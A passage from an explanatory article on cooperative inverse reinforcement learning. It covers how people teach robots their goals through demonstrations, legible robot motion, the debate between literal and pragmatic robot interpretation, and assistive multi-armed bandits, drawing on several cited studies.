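| 0.50 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At θ = 0.49, the person gives up 0.02 in reward and gains about 4.1 overall. At θ = 0.445, they would also prefer the robot to make 50 of each, but only slightly, so signaling this would lose more reward than it gains.

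The person's new behaviour gives the robot no reason to change what it does. If the robot knows the person's thresholds, it still arrives at an average θ of 0.5 after seeing one of each, and about 0.22 after seeing two staples, so it makes the same things as before. If it still believes the person is ignoring it, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 when it is really 0.49, but it does the right thing despite this small error.

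The gain is smaller when averaged over everybody, because only 11 per cent of people have a θ between the two thresholds. Teaching raises the average total from 69 to about 69.27, close to the 69.28 it would reach if the robot knew θ from the start.

### Why an expert demonstration is not the best reply

Robot designers often assume *demonstration by expert*, in which the person picks the action with the most immediate reward and takes no account of what the robot will learn. Write π^E for that policy and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. Theorem 3 of the paper states that there are games in which

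br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E

If the person demonstrates as an expert, the robot's best response is to infer the goal by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But the office-supplies game proves that the person's best response to that robot is not to demonstrate as an expert. A robot designed for expert demonstrations therefore gives its users a reason to stop providing them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell designers to expect this of experienced users. Both players earn the same reward, so the person already wants the robot to do well and doesn't need to be told to teach.

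The theorem proves only that such games exist, not that they are common. In the example, the effect disappears if the robot can make 45 of each instead of 50. It would then face the same trade-off as the person, and making 90 of the preferred kind would be best for every θ. The robot would only need to know whether θ is above or below one half, which expert behaviour already reveals. Teaching is worthwhile in the original example because the robot has an option that the person lacks, and whether that option is best depends on how strong the preference is.

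Finding the best pair of policies is hard in general, because each player's best choice depends on the other's. Theorem 1 makes it easier by turning the game into a problem for one imaginary coordinator who chooses both policies without knowing θ. It follows that at least one best pair depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ, so a teaching action teaches only by changing that belief. However, the two players have to agree on their policies in advance, which the paper describes as unrealistic for a person and a machine.

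### Instructive demonstrations in a navigation task

In larger problems, nobody can compute the person's best response by listing every possibility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a shortcut for rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as how close a position is to each of several landmarks. Let φ(τ) be the total amount of each feature along a path τ, and let φ_θ be the totals the robot would expect, on average, from a person with goal θ. The person picks the path that maximizes

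φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward from the path. The second is a penalty for looking unlike a person with the true goal, and η sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose one patch of ground gives a reward of 10 per step and another gives 9. The demonstration lasts twenty steps, and moving between the patches takes no time. An expert spends all twenty steps on the better patch and earns 200. If the robot expects a noisy person with this goal to spend about eleven steps on the better patch and nine on the other, the expert seems to place no value on the second patch. Splitting the time eleven to nine earns 191 and matches the robot's expectations exactly, so it incurs no penalty. With η = 0.1, the penalty reduces the expert's score to 183.8, which is lower than the 191 for splitting the time.

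In the experiment, a simulated person steered the robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then started again from a random position and acted alone. It learned from the person's steering through maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which applies the Boltzmann idea to whole paths. The researchers drew 500 random sets of reward weights and ran each with an expert demonstration and an instructive one, in versions with 3 and 10 features. In the paper's example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that spot is. The instructive path visits both areas of high reward, so the robot can also use the second area when it starts from a random position.

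Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the robot's regret, the error in its estimated rewards, and the difference between the behaviour implied by the estimated rewards and by the true ones. The three measures were only loosely related, so these results are partly independent. On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, perhaps because a short path gives little information about ten weights at once.

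Two features of the experiment's design favour teaching. The simulated teacher knew exactly which algorithm the robot used, and regret measured only what the robot lost afterwards, not what the person gave up during the demonstration. The experiment shows that instructive demonstrations teach better, but the paperclip game is the better evidence that they can be worth the lost reward.

A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the person to be, using a parameter that works like β. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path. If it expects perfection, it cannot distinguish between goals that share an optimal path, even when a teacher is willing to deviate from that path to show which goal is right.

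### Showing and doing in people

The people in these examples calculate exactly what the robot will infer. To find out whether real people do anything similar, *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing it to somebody else.

Their model of a shower has two steps. An observer watches a path j and works out the probability of each reward function R by Bayes' rule, assuming that the person is simply doing the task. The shower then chooses among paths according to how well they would convince that observer:

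P(show j | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | j)^α

The larger α is, the more strongly a person showing their goal favours the clearest route. Suppose two equally short routes lead to goal X, and the inner one runs closer to goal Y. A person who is only doing the task takes each route 45 per cent of the time if they want X. If they want Y, they end up at X by mistake 8 per cent of the time by the inner route and 2 per cent by the outer. An observer who begins undecided is therefore 85 per cent sure of X after seeing the inner route and 96 per cent sure after seeing the outer. With α = 10, a person showing that their goal is X takes the outer route about 77 per cent of the time, whereas a person only doing the task takes the two equally often.

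The first experiment tested this prediction on a small grid with three possible goals. Sixty people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, and the analysis covers 59. One group, the doers, earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group, the showers, earned a bonus based on how well a partner who saw their moves could do the task. For two of the goals, the model favoured a particular approach, and participants attempted each of these goals three times. Showers used the clearer approach an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for doers. Showers also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

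In that experiment, the clearer route was not longer than the other. The second experiment, which analysed data from 58 people, gave participants more opportunity to behave oddly. They crossed a grid of tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were harmless, and each of three colours was either harmless or took away 2 points per step. Participants who were showing the task knew that a partner would have to apply what the partner saw to a different grid.

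| Measure | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of steps on coloured tiles after the first one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Showers wandered through every safe colour and went back and forth across the boundaries between them, as the model predicts. The model explained their behaviour better than a standard planner with extra randomness did. Ho and colleagues then gave both groups' paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are simply doing the task. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the showers' paths.

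However, the two groups won about the same number of points. Extra steps on safe tiles did not reduce the score, so the participants who were teaching made extra effort but gave up hardly any reward. By the strict definition, most of what they did was not a deviation. The experiment shows that people change their behaviour to inform others, but not whether they will give up reward to do so.

### When showing costs something

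*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) provides that test. It also reanalyses the coloured-tile data from the same 58 people, so it does not independently replicate the earlier result. The reanalysis does strengthen the case that showers were planning around an observer, because adding such planning to the model greatly improved its account of the showers' behaviour and made no significant difference for the doers. When new participants watched the recordings, the showers' demonstrations multiplied their odds of correctly judging a colour by about 1.5.

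In the new task, players lost 1 point for every step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile. Strong jumpers worked three times out of four, and weak ones one time in four. Of the 80 people who played, 41 had to show a partner which kind of jumper it was, and they won or lost 50 points depending on whether the partner could tell.

Showers made about 0.7 more jumps per round than doers, and the odds that any given jump risked landing on red were about 2.7 times as high for showers. A strong jumper loses 2.5 points on average by jumping over a red tile. The shower earned 100 more points if the partner answered correctly than if the partner answered incorrectly. Ignoring points lost to extra steps, the risk was therefore worth taking if it raised the partner's chance of answering correctly by more than 2.5 percentage points.

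The risky jumps also give evidence about how showers think. An observer who thinks about intentions will reason that nobody would jump over a red tile without expecting to clear it, so even a failed jump suggests that the jumper is strong. An observer who only counted how often jumps succeeded would learn as much from a safe jump as from a risky one. Among the simulated showers, only those who assumed that observers think about intentions took more risks than doers.

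Among 320 people who watched the recordings, the odds of a correct answer more than doubled when the player was trying to teach rather than just play. These players were teaching how the tiles worked, not what they themselves wanted, so the result is only indirect evidence about goals. But it is good evidence that people will accept an expected loss to inform somebody, at least for small stakes in an online game.

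### Teaching a robot takes practice

People have a lifetime of practice at being understood by other people, but robots learn differently. Studies with robot learners suggest that even someone who means to teach well can give a demonstration that completes the task but teaches the robot poorly. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) starts from simulated demonstrations that all complete the task. Differences in their path, timing or angle of contact still reduced the success rate of the robots that learned from them by 70 percentage points on average.

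The researchers then gave some of 20 novices visual guidance based on how well robots performed after learning from different demonstrations. Once the guidance was switched off, robots that learned from the trained novices had a success rate 63 percentage points higher at moving blocks, and 55 points higher at a longer task, than robots that learned from the untrained novices. Two months later, the trained group still led by 24 points at avoiding obstacles and 39 at handling unfamiliar fruit.

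Two earlier studies found similar benefits. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, report that guidance improved robot learning by 89 per cent on the skill people had practised and 70 per cent on new ones, with only eight demonstrations. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) reports gains of 79 and 64 per cent. In that study, unguided people began with large movements aimed straight at the target, much as people choose extreme examples when teaching a concept. When they later tried to improve, most changed the direction of their movements but never the size.

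These studies measure how well a robot performs a skill, not how well it infers a goal. Still, they suggest a limit to the prediction that experienced users will teach well. People seem to exaggerate readily, but may need help finding out which exaggerations a particular robot can use.

### Legible and predictable motion

The same trade-off appears when the robot moves and the person has to work out its goal. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two properties that designers had tended to treat as one. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from the motion.

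When a robot reaches for one of two bottles, the shortest path may not be the one that makes its goal clearest. Suppose the bottles stand 40 cm ahead of its hand and 20 cm apart, one to the left and one to the right, and the robot wants the right-hand one. An observer considers a path less likely the longer it is, by a factor of e for each extra 10 cm. On the direct path, the robot's hand is 5 cm to the right of centre at the halfway point, and the observer is only 61 per cent sure of the goal. If the hand swings out to 15 cm, the observer is 76 per cent sure at the same distance forward, but the path is 11 per cent longer.

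*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested the distinction on 432 people who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, legible motion averaged 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Other participants rated how well each path matched what they had expected, and the predictable path scored 0.8 points higher than the legible one on a seven-point scale.

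Both effects were small, and the second did not hold for HERB, whose legible path matched expectations at least as well as its direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle and got five different answers. One person thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other bottle. A signal works by departing from what the observer expects, so its designer has to know what the observer expects.

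Exaggeration can also go too far. Dragan and Srinivasa made seven versions of the dot's path, each allowed to stray further from the direct path than the last, and showed them to about 300 people. Legibility rose at first, then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident about the goal when the path was moderately exaggerated than when it was direct or extremely exaggerated. After the most exaggerated path, they were also more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. The model used to generate the motion included only two goals, but viewers could think of others.

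### When teaching does not pay

A short deployment is the first thing that can make teaching a waste. In the paperclip game, a person with θ = 0.45 gives up 0.10 to gain 0.5 from the robot's turn. If the robot made only a fifth as much (10 of each kind or 18 of one), the gain would also be 0.10, and the person would have no reason to teach. A person with θ = 0.49 would keep teaching until the robot's output fell to about 1/200 of the original. The person bears the loss from teaching once, but the benefit grows the longer the robot uses what it learned. *general cooperative inverse rl convergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that a person and a robot can settle on policies that neither could improve much alone, but it has to assume a future long enough for the person to inform the robot and for both to change what they do.

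A long deployment does not make it worth giving up reward to teach if the robot will only repeat the task it has watched. Ho and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that the best way to teach a single task is then to do it and let the learner copy. They therefore told the participants giving demonstrations that their partner would face a different grid.

Some signals sacrifice too much reward to be worthwhile, however useful the information. The jump over a red tile risked 10 points for the chance of a 100-point difference, but if the penalty for the red tile had been 1,000 points, the same jump would have lost 250 on average and could never have been worth it. Where a mistake can injure someone, a person may have to inform the robot another way, such as by telling it. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared demonstration with language in a teaching game. Differences in perception between teacher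 and learner impaired language more than demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

Finally, the observer may not understand. If the robot assumes the person in the kitchen is choosing at random, it will learn nothing from the biscuits, and the person will have given up a better dinner and get no puddings in return. If a robot that misses the signal orders nothing, eating the biscuits is worthwhile only when the chance of being understood is above one in four, since the person gives up 1 for a chance of gaining 4. Misunderstanding can be much worse than a missed signal. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies people who use their actions purely as a code to help a robot choose among several options. The pair can learn as well as any pair could if the robot knows the code, but there is no limit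 to how badly they can do if it decodes the actions differently.

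## How a robot should read a person who may be teaching

If a friend says they ate some of the pizza in the fridge, the listener expects leftovers, because a helpful friend who had finished the pizza would have said so. "Some" doesn't strictly rule out "all", so the listener is making a *pragmatic* inference, which takes into account why the speaker chose those words. Ho and colleagues use this example in their 2020 paper to explain how people understand demonstrations.

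A *literal robot* interprets each action as if the person were acting alone, while a *pragmatic robot* considers that the person may have chosen it to inform the robot. The pragmatic robot can learn more from the same action, but it can also infer a message the person didn't intend.

### The most a literal robot can learn from one action

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the two robots in a block-building task. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks, and only the person knows which. They have already stacked one block on another. The person adds the next block, and then the robot adds the last one. One shape is an upright L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side. The other, called the low shape here, needs both remaining blocks at the side. Each correct block earns the pair 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1.

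A person who wants the low shape has to put their block at the side. A person who wants the L can put theirs in either place, because the robot can add the other block afterwards. If people are perfectly rational and ignore the robot, those who want the low shape choose the side every time and those who want the L choose it half the time. Let b be the robot's prior belief in the low shape. After seeing a block at the side, a literal robot's belief is

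P(low | side) = b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the robot's *inference ceiling*. It is below 1 for any b below 1, and a more rational person can't raise it, because the formula is already for a perfectly rational person. More generally, if the true goal has k optimal actions, all of which are also among a rival goal's m optimal actions, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

With b = 0.2, a person who wants the low shape gets an L wherever they put the first block. If they put it at the side, the robot's belief in the low shape rises to only one third. The robot then expects the pair to earn 1.33 points if it adds a block on top and 0.67 if it adds one at the side, so it chooses the top and completes an L. If the person starts with the top, the robot becomes certain that they want an L and completes it with a block at the side.

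The same thing happens whenever the ceiling is below one half, that is, when b is below 1/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal robot *incorrigible* in these cases, because the person has no action that would correct it.

### Four levels of reasoning

The pragmatic robot avoids the ceiling by modeling how a helpful person would act with a literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build its reasoning in four levels.

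| Level | Agent | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Person acting alone | Picks the best action for the goal and ignores the robot |
| R1 | Literal robot | Assumes the person is H0, updates its belief and acts on it |
| H2 | Pedagogic person | Predicts R1's response to each action and picks the action with the best joint result |
| R3 | Pragmatic robot | Assumes the person is H2, updates its belief and acts on it |

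Only R3 is a real robot. The other three are models that it uses to interpret what the person does.

The imagined literal robot follows the Boltzmann model, so it sometimes chooses the option it prefers less. Suppose its β is 1 and b is 0.2. If the person starts at the side, the literal robot prefers the top by 0.67 points, so it chooses the side with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.67) ≈ 0.34. If the person starts on top, it prefers the side by 2 points, so it chooses the top with probability 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. The pedagogic person can use these probabilities to calculate the value of each opening.

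| Person's goal | Start at the side | Start on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 |
| L | 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 |

A person who wants the low shape still starts at the side. A person who wants the L is no longer indifferent. They start on top, because the literal robot is then less likely to spoil the shape. If the pedagogic person is perfectly rational, the probability that they start an L at the side falls from one half to zero, and the pragmatic robot's belief after seeing a block at the side is

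P(low | side) = 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0) = 1

The robot adds its block at the side and completes the low shape. It also chooses the side if the person starts on top, since that completes the L. So the pragmatic robot always puts its block in the same place, and the position of the person's block determines the shape.

The robot is less certain if the person is less than perfectly rational. With the same imagined robot, the robot's belief in the low shape reaches 0.31 for a person with β = 1, 0.71 with β = 5, and 0.95 with β = 10.

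The signal also depends on the imagined robot's slips. If the literal robot never slipped, both openings would be worth 0 to a person who wants the low shape and 2 to a person who wants the L, so neither would have a reason to prefer one. If it slips very rarely, the reason is tiny. With a β of 10 for the imagined robot, starting on top gains the person who wants the L only 0.0025 points, which hardly anybody would notice. The person's own β would have to be about 1,700 to make the pragmatic robot 95 per cent sure. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that the resulting convention is a *focal point*, a solution that people settle on because it stands out. People seem more likely to reach the convention that way than by doing the calculation, but that assumption would need testing.

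### When one action is enough

The pragmatic robot's method gives the best possible result for the whole task if two conditions hold:

- **Distinct signals.** Each goal has at least one best action for the pedagogic person, and no goal shares a best action with another.
- **No cost to the task.** After any of these signals, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

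Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call games that meet both conditions *action-separable*. The proof is that a perfectly rational person's signal removes all of the robot's uncertainty, so the pair earns as much as a fully informed pair, which is the most any pair can earn.

The second condition excludes cases in which people give up reward to teach. In the kitchen, a person with a sweet tooth would earn 7 by cooking if the robot already knew to order puddings, but earns only 6 by signalling with biscuits. In the block task, the person can teach without losing reward, because starting on top is informative and is also one of two equally good ways to build an L.

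The first condition limits how many goals the robot can handle, because each goal needs at least one action of its own. The house-building game in *AssistanceZero* has more than 20,000 possible actions, far too few to give each of its 10⁴⁰⁰ goals a separate one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work actions that narrow down the goal without settling it.

Their algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks both conditions as it runs:

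1. For each goal, work out what a rational person acting alone would do.
2. For each action open to the person, work out the literal robot's new belief and its likely responses.
3. For each goal, find the actions that earn a pedagogic person the most, given those responses.
4. Stop if two goals share an action or if any signal costs the pair reward. Otherwise, read each signal as the goal it belongs to.

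The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. That is no slower than planning for a robot that already knows the goal. The block task has only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method in a simulation of the same task, over a range of priors and levels of rationality. The literal robot's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approached 1. The simulated people behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed, so the test confirms the mathematics but provides no evidence about real people.

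### Soup, salad and a pause

The idea of pairing a teaching person with a pragmatic robot goes back to Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. They had to deal with an infinite regress, in which the robot has beliefs about the person's goal, the person has beliefs about the robot's beliefs, the robot has beliefs about those, and so on. The coordinator in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem avoids the regress, but only for two rational players who agree on their policies in advance.

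Fisac and colleagues instead assume that the person is noisily rational and can estimate what the robot believes. If the robot's belief is b_R and its current action is a_R, the person chooses action a_H with probability

P(a_H | s, b_R, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ))

Here Q is the total reward the pair can expect, including reward from how the robot uses anything it learns from a_H. The robot uses the same formula to update its belief. The definition is circular because Q depends on how the robot interprets actions, and that interpretation depends on Q. The solution is a fixed point, where the person's choices and the robot's interpretation are consistent with each other.

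In a simulated kitchen, a person and a robot cook together. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. The person acts the same way whether the robot is literal or pragmatic, and waits on the second turn. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out that they want soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so this person probably wants soup.

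Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish when there were four recipes and the robot began with no idea which one the person wanted.

| Person's β | Person acts alone, literal robot | Person teaches, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

With β = 2.5, the teaching person and pragmatic robot do about as well as a perfectly rational person with a literal robot. But the two columns differ in both the person and the robot, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from the robot's interpretation alone. It also omits the case where the robot expects teaching but the person isn't teaching.

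Even a person and a robot who both reason this way can misunderstand each other, because there may be more than one fixed point. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue is the obvious convention, but pressing blue for red works just as well if both the person and the robot expect it. In the block task, the model of the person acting alone selects one convention.

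The calculation is also slow. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation it needs and found that teaching and pragmatic interpretation still emerged in larger problems. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider even this version too slow for a robot that has to respond as it works, and they intend their one-step method to be fast enough.

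### Expecting a lesson from someone who isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019) raise the main objection in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. In their example, a robot tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed by watching a person walk to a goal. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either route, but a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

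Now the person takes the pavement. If the robot began undecided, a literal robot is two thirds sure that the grass is forbidden, by the same formula as in the block task, while a pragmatic robot is certain. That certainty is unwarranted if the person wasn't teaching. If they were, the literal robot should be more sure than it is.

Milli and Dragan prove that one of these errors is never worse than the other. Let U(person, robot) be the reward that a pair earns, or the accuracy of the robot's inference. In any game where both players share the same payoff,

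U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, pragmatic)

The proof has one step for each inequality. First, the pragmatic robot is by definition the best reply to a person who is teaching. Second, a person who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as a person who doesn't, since that is the purpose of teaching. The teaching can be imperfect, as long as it doesn't make things worse. Third, the literal robot is the best reply to a person who isn't teaching.

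The block task illustrates the ranking. With b = 0.2, perfectly rational people and robots that never slip, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 100% | 80% |
| Person doesn't teach | 60% | 80% |

The literal robot always ends up with an L, which is right for 80 per cent of people. The pragmatic robot fails when a person who wants an L happens to start at the side, and people who aren't teaching start there half the time.

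Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice if the designer doesn't know whether people will teach. The ranking alone doesn't establish this, because it compares a pragmatic robot paired with a person who isn't teaching to a literal robot paired with a person who is, and a designer chooses only the robot. The pragmatic robot gains 20 percentage points when the person teaches (first row) and loses 20 when the person doesn't (second row), so it is the better choice here if more than half of people teach. The gain and the loss will differ in other games, and the theorem doesn't limit either.

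### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan therefore reused Ho and colleagues' recordings of people either doing or demonstrating the coloured-tile task. The three colours gave eight possible reward functions. The robots started by treating all eight as equally likely, then watched a demonstration and guessed the most probable one.

The pragmatic robot needed a model of a teacher, in which the person maximizes the grid's reward plus a bonus equal to κ times the increase in a literal robot's belief in the true reward function. The model and its settings came from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, who had chosen them so that the model's behavior would resemble the demonstrations.

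As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot was with people who were. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one when people were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so the data don't show that the literal robot is better with teachers, but they also give no sign of the advantage the pragmatic robot was expected to have.

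With simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot did have that advantage, so the real teachers must have differed from the model. Some people told to teach may not have done so. The non-teaching model fit better for 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0 per cent of those told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70 per cent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

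They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles, following the teaching model on a fraction α of moves. The single value that best fitted the whole group was 0.5, and the pragmatic robot was 97 per cent accurate with simulated people who had that value. When each simulated person had the α that best fitted a real participant, accuracy fell to 90 per cent again. Differences between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did.

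Even at 90 per cent, the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot in simulation, so mixed styles explain only part of the result. Real teachers also departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan consider this the strongest reason to prefer the literal robot, which handled those departures better.

The mixed model predicted people's moves far better, but using it did not help the pragmatic robot. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how a better prediction of behaviour can lead to a worse inference about goals. Suppose three people want A and six want B. One of the three and two of the six make the same ambiguous move, and the others make moves that reveal their goal. An accurate model predicts that one third of each group will make the ambiguous move, so a robot that starts undecided stays undecided after seeing it. If the model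 is right about the A group but wrongly predicts that two thirds of the B group will make the move, the robot becomes 67 per cent sure of B. That happens to be correct, since two of the three people who made the move want B.

The accurate model does worse in this example only because the robot's prior is also wrong. If the robot had known that twice as many people want B, the accurate model would also have given 67 per cent. The example proves that a better model of the person doesn't guarantee better inference, but it doesn't explain what went wrong with the tiles.

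Human observers fared better than the pragmatic robot. In an experiment with previously collected demonstrations, Ho and colleagues told some observers that the demonstrator had meant to communicate and told others that the demonstrator had not. Observers learned more when the demonstrator had really been showing the task, and also when they believed the demonstrator had meant to communicate. People seem to gain from reading demonstrations pragmatically, so the robot's weakness in Milli and Dragan's test may come from its particular model of teaching. The demonstrators also thought they were teaching another person, and might have taught a robot differently.

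Simulations of language give some support to both sides. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), learners with a model of pragmatic speech learned much better from a pragmatic speaker than learners without one, who struggled. But when speaker and listener didn't quite agree on what words meant, even sophisticated pragmatic listeners benefited from explicit, literal speech.

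### Control over the outcome

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan by changing what counts as success. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to a person's actions, and so gives the person more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of the person is accurate. They add that literal robots tend to be overconfident.

The block task supports the point about control. With b = 0.2, the one person in five who wants the low shape can never get it from a literal robot. With a pragmatic robot, everyone can get the shape they want by choosing the right first block. This remains true even if the robot is wrong about how people usually behave, because the result depends only on what the robot does after each block.

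Milli and Dragan's objection, however, is about what people actually do. If nobody in the block task is teaching, the literal robot fails the 20 per cent of people who want the low shape, and the pragmatic robot fails the 40 per cent who want an L and start at the side. Those people could get their L by starting on top, but they have no reason to know that. The extra control also exists only when the prior is strongly against the true goal. When b is above 1/3, the literal robot also puts its block at the side, so the two robots behave identically.

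The reply is therefore strongest when people use the robot repeatedly and can see what it does. After getting the wrong shape from a pragmatic robot, a person can start on top next time, but with a literal robot they may have nothing better to try. The reply is weakest when the person gives one demonstration and the robot then acts alone, or when the first mistake is costly. The tile data can't settle the disagreement, because participants never saw what a robot had concluded and couldn't correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test their robot with people who depart from its model, so only the argument supports the claim that the robot helps regardless of the model's accuracy.

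A designer can also learn the model of the person from data instead of choosing between the two assumptions. *AssistanceZero* used recordings of five people building houses in the video game Minecraft, half the time alone and half the time with a human helper. Models that imitated these recordings predicted people's actions much better than models that assumed near-optimal pursuit of reward. Combining imitation with planning produced the best assistant. Participants in a later study rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained only to copy one. They were impressed by how it took corrections. When a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others that were wrong in the same way. The study didn't compare literal and pragmatic versions of the assistant, but it does show that real people can correct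 a robot through their actions without agreeing on a convention in advance.

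## People who are still finding out what they like

Every person described so far has known their own goal, even if they pursued it badly. But people often have to find out what they like. Someone who has just bought four unfamiliar teas can only learn which one they prefer by drinking them. Each cup of a worse tea is a deviation if we judge it against the best of the four.

When a person is trying different teas, a robot can learn which ones they like by watching what they ask for next. If they ask for the same tea again, they probably liked the last cup, and if they switch, they probably didn't. Trial and error can therefore reveal rewards that only the person experiences, provided the robot knows roughly how the person learns.

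In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) give an example in which a person's choices reveal their preference only while they are still learning. A machine has two buttons. One gives an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the machine swaps the fruit. When ε is one half, each button is equally likely to give either fruit. A person who knows this presses at random, so a robot watching them learns nothing about which fruit they prefer. But if someone who hasn't worked this out yet presses a button, gets an apple and presses the same button again, they probably like apples.

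Suppose a fruit the person likes is worth 1 and one they dislike is worth −1. The learner takes the first result as their estimate of that button's value and assumes the untried button is worth 0. With β = 1, they press the same button again 73 per cent of the time after a fruit they like and 27 per cent of the time after one they dislike. A robot that sees the fruit gains about 0.16 bits from the second press, or 0.94 bits if β is 5. When the buttons work reliably, though, the informed person gives the robot more information. With β = 1, each of their presses gives 0.47 bits, while the learner's first press gives none.

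### The assistive multi-armed bandit

A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards the chooser doesn't know. The name comes from slot machines, so the options are called "arms" and choosing one is called "pulling" it. The four teas are a bandit with four arms. The chooser has to balance exploration (trying arms to learn about them) against exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best so far).

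In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan and colleagues put a robot between the person and the arms. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms the robot has pulled so far and the rewards that followed.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

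In the tea example, the person asks for Assam, the robot brings Assam or something else, and only the person finds out whether the tea was good. Their shared goal is to keep total regret low.

A robot can easily help someone who already knows what they want. If the person asks for the best tea more often than any other, the robot can serve whatever they have asked for most. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. For two teas that differ by 0.4 in average reward, and a person who asks for the better one nine times in ten, the limit is 0.4 / (√0.9 − √0.1)² = 1. Someone who has to learn about the teas from scratch can't match this, because their regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

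Learners are harder to help, because they may give up on a good tea after one bad cup. But Chan and colleagues show that the average regret per round can still fall to zero if the person meets a weak condition, which is to suggest the tea with the best average to date more often than any other tea. The robot usually serves the tea they have suggested most, but it also serves each of the others occasionally, and less often as time goes on. The extra cups let the person try every tea enough times to judge it, and following the most frequent suggestion keeps the person's occasional mistakes from determining what the robot usually serves.

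### Win-stay, lose-shift

Average regret can fall to zero very slowly, so Chan and colleagues also looked for people whom a robot could help to learn as fast as possible. One such person would never learn properly alone, because they follow *win-stay, lose-shift*, a rule for rewards that are either 1 or 0. They choose the same arm again after a 1 and switch to one of the others at random after a 0.

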